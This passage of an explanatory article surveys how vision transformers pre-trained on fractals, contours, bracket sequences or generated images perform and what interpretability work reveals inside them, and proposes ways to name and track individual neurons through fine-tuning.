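| Smooth random noise | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| Random straight lines, labelled by their number | 95.6% | 71.9% |
| Overlapping simple shapes | 95.9% | 72.8% |
| Smooth curves | 96.7% | 82.8% |
| Nested contours | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| Fractals | 96.8% | 86.0% |

Nested contours did almost as well as fractals, so the self-similarity of fractals can't be essential. But on CIFAR-10, noise without any outlines also provided most of the benefit. Contours beat noise mainly on cars, where the overlapping shapes, which also have clear edges, did hardly better than noise.

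In another test, the researchers broke up the contours by drawing 1,000 lines over them in the background colour, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 95.5% to 46.2%. (The paper's text swaps the two conditions, but its argument only makes sense this way round.) Similarly, fractals worked as training images when drawn with at least 50,000 dots, enough to form visible outlines, but failed with 10,000 or fewer.

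Kataoka and colleagues take these failures as support for their hypothesis. However, the 46.2% accuracy after pre-training on broken contours is far below the 78.3% of a model with no pre-training, and a mere lack of contours wouldn't explain why pre-training did harm. Giving the line drawings random labels lowered accuracy further, to 13.5%. Perhaps any task that the network can't learn leaves it with bad starting weights, and the broken contours made the classes too hard to tell apart. A fairer test would break the contours but keep the classes easy to distinguish in some other way.

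The training task also affects which parts of an image a model attends to. Otake and colleagues found that a ViT trained to classify fractals attended mostly to boundaries, while one trained to compare them also attended to textures and interiors. A model may therefore attend to boundaries partly because they help identify a fractal's class.

### What researchers have seen inside

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine individual neurons, sparse autoencoder features or circuits in a ViT pre-trained on formula-driven images. Existing work on interpreting such models consists mostly of visualisations. Ding and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as "still emerging" even for ViTs in general.

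Nakashima and colleagues compared a model pre-trained on fractals with one pre-trained on ImageNet. The weights that turn an image patch into a token can be displayed as small pictures, called filters. The two models' filters were similar, but the fractal model's spread across the whole patch, while the ImageNet model's were concentrated near the centre. The models' position embeddings were also similar. The fractal model's attention reached further across the image, which the researchers attribute to the model following long, complex outlines. In the example photographs shown, both models attended to the main objects. These comparisons do not identify what individual neurons respond to.

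Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, trained Small ViTs on a related kind of image, abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, and tested them on photographs without fine-tuning. The models clearly separated a bicycle or a zebra from its background. The best of them scored 55.9 on a measure of how well the main directions among the patch vectors match human-drawn outlines of objects, compared with 62.1 for a ViT trained on the scene photographs in Places and 36.7 for one with random weights.

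But the models often failed to group the parts of an object together. The centre and spokes of a bicycle wheel had similar vectors in models trained on photographs but different ones in the pattern-trained model, which also separated the hand of a dial from its face. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that a model has to be trained on images of wheels to learn to group their parts.

This would explain many of its mistakes. The researchers classified each photograph by finding the labelled photographs with the most similar vectors. For a picture of a weighing scale, the closest match had similar-looking regions but showed something else. On ImageNet, this method gave 37.9% accuracy with the best pattern-trained model and 47.3% with the Places model. The examples of wheels and dials are only illustrations, so nobody knows how much of the gap such mistakes account for.

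### A warm-up without images

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, began training a ViT on sequences of brackets, such as `([]){}`. They used 64 kinds of bracket and gave each sequence as many symbols as an image has patches. A fixed random vector represented each symbol, in place of the usual patch embedding. They hid half of the closing brackets and trained the ViT to fill them in, a task that requires tracking which brackets are still open. They then discarded the random vectors and the prediction layer, and trained the whole model on photographs as usual.

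For a Base ViT, this warm-up raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.49% to 79.21%. It used 3.8 million sequences, 1% of the number of training examples in the image stage. With the warm-up, the model needed 28% fewer image examples to match the original accuracy. An equally short warm-up on fractals gave 78.06%, but the researchers reset the patch embedding afterwards, which erased any filters it had learned from the fractals.

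They ran the controls with a Tiny ViT on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

| Starting weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 68.52% |
| Warm-up on nested brackets | 71.98% |
| Warm-up on the same symbols in random order | 67.22% |
| Warm-up on strings repeated twice | 66.44% |
| Warm-up on brackets that may cross | 70.11% |
| Nested brackets, weights then shuffled within each layer | 69.51% |
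| Nested brackets, first four layers only | 68.91% |
| Nested brackets, middle four layers only | 70.19% |
| Nested brackets, last four layers only | 71.66% |

The order of the symbols and the arrangement of the weights both matter, although shuffled weights kept over a quarter of the gain. The last four layers alone provided about 90% of the gain, which is surprising because the early layers usually matter most when vision models transfer to new tasks. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the useful information is almost exclusively in the late layers. That is too strong, because the middle four layers alone provided nearly half of the gain.

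They also classify repeated strings as the simplest of their three languages, although repeated strings are harder to recognise than nested brackets in the standard hierarchy of formal languages. The results therefore suggest that nesting helps, not that more complex languages do.

The experiments locate the benefit but don't show how the layers produce it. A circuit study could investigate this, but it would need the random vectors and the prediction layer, which the method discards. Without the vectors, an analyst can generate unlimited bracket sequences but can't give the model the inputs it was trained on. With both saved, the study would be easy to set up, since changing one opening bracket changes only the correct closing bracket. The analyst could find the heads that match the pairs, then check what those heads do after training on photographs.

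### Naming features that have no familiar counterpart

For a model pre-trained on fractals, the analyst can generate as many new probe images as needed from the pre-training distribution, so even a trigger that appears in one image per million can be found with enough computing time. These images can also be used to train a sparse autoencoder or compute averages for ablation. The analyst also knows the exact coefficients that generated each image, which no collection of photographs provides.

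Those coefficients could serve as names, such as "active when $b_2$ is above 0.4". But the same coefficient can affect two fractals very differently, and different sets of coefficients can produce the same fractal. For example, replacing two maps with the four ways of applying them twice in a row leaves the shape unchanged. To test how well coefficients predict appearance, Otake and colleagues reduced each fractal's coefficients to six averages and checked whether the closer of two fractals by these averages was also closer in shape. This held in 80.6% of comparisons within a class, but only 46.8% of comparisons between unrelated classes, slightly worse than guessing. A fuller description than six averages might do better.

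A more useful name would refer to a property that fractals and photographs can share, such as the direction of an edge, a sharp bend, a loose end or a closed loop. The analyst can measure these properties in thousands of fractals and see which one best predicts a neuron's activation. If none predicts it well, a set of example images and a range of coefficients may be the best available description. Automatic labelling with CLIP would probably return words like "lace" or "snowflake". These labels would reflect CLIP's training on photographs, since the fractal model was not trained on images of lace or snow.

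### Following one neuron from fractals to photographs

Suppose a neuron in a fractal model responds strongly to one particular fractal. To plot a tuning curve, the analyst could borrow a procedure from Otake and colleagues, who multiplied one coefficient in all of a fractal's maps by 33 factors $s$ between 0.6 and 1.4. They measured changes in the images, not in neurons. Because the program places dots at random, simply redrawing one of their fractals shifted its shape by 0.53 pixels on average, while the largest changes to its coefficients shifted it by 2.2 to 3.6 pixels. The analyst should therefore draw each version $M$ times and average the neuron's activation $a$:

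$$R(s)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}a\big(x(s,m)\big),$$

where $x(s,m)$ is drawing number $m$ with factor $s$. It also helps to choose a fractal whose maps all shrink distances. For such fractals, the change in shape grew steadily with the change in the coefficient in 91% of the sweeps, compared with 49% for the others.

Suppose $R$ is 0.2 at $s=0.8$ and 3.0 at $s=1.2$, while redrawing changes the activation by only about 0.3. As $s$ increases, two arms of the fractal meet and close a loop, so the analyst guesses that the neuron detects closed loops.

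The neuron might instead respond to one fractal class and not to its neighbour. When Otake and colleagues gradually changed one fractal's coefficients into another's, the vectors of a convolutional network trained on fractal classes jumped about 60% of the way along. The jump appeared in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, but it is still a reason for caution. The analyst can test the guess on open and closed loops in fractals from many other classes, and on plain drawn rings with and without a gap.

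The next step is to show the neuron photographs of rings, handles and wheels, along with copies edited to break each loop. Fractals have empty backgrounds and photographs don't, so the analyst should also include white outlines traced from the photographs on black. After fine-tuning the model, the analyst repeats all the measurements. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
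|---|---|---|
| Fractals, loop closed | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Fractals, loop open | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Traced outlines, loop closed | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Traced outlines, loop open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Photographs, loop closed | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Photographs, loop open | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In this case, the neuron detected loops from the start, but before fine-tuning, the texture and background of photographs kept it from responding to the loops in them. Someone who had tested it only on photographs at that stage would have called it dead. If it responded only to wheels after fine-tuning, and not to rings or handles, "closed loop" would no longer be the right name for what it detects.

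Fine-tuning can also reorganise a layer, so that neuron 500 responds to what neuron 900 responded to before. To check this, the analyst can record every neuron in the layer on the same photographs before and after fine-tuning, and see whether neuron 500's new activations correlate best with its own old ones. Fine-tuning a second model from random weights would show whether loop detectors also appear without pre-training on fractals.

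If a clinic fine-tunes a fractal model on its patients' retinal photographs, part of the training data is confidential again. An outside analyst can study the original model with its real training images, but needs substitutes for the patients' photographs to study the fine-tuned one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model look up similar labelled photographs, which leaves its weights unchanged. All the information from photographs stays in a separate collection, where the clinic can inspect or delete it.

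### Generated photographs

Images generated by a diffusion model are also synthetic data, but they show familiar things such as dogs and bridges, so the features of models trained on them can have everyday names. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) introduced SynCLR, which learned from 600 million images generated from 150 million synthetic captions.

If the developers release the generated images, the analyst has the complete training set. If they don't, the analyst needs the same generator, captions, settings and random seeds to remake the images exactly. With only the generator and captions, the analyst can generate new images from nearly the same distribution, which is enough for most purposes.

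But the generator itself learned from photographs, which may be unavailable. Suppose a model trained on generated images associates students with men. The analyst can count the men in the generated pictures of students and may find that the association came from those pictures. To find out why the generator drew so many men, the analyst would need its training images and captions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images and captions from the collection that LAION withdrew for eight months, and many commercial generators' training data was never public. Fractals avoid this problem because the program that draws them contains no information from photographs.
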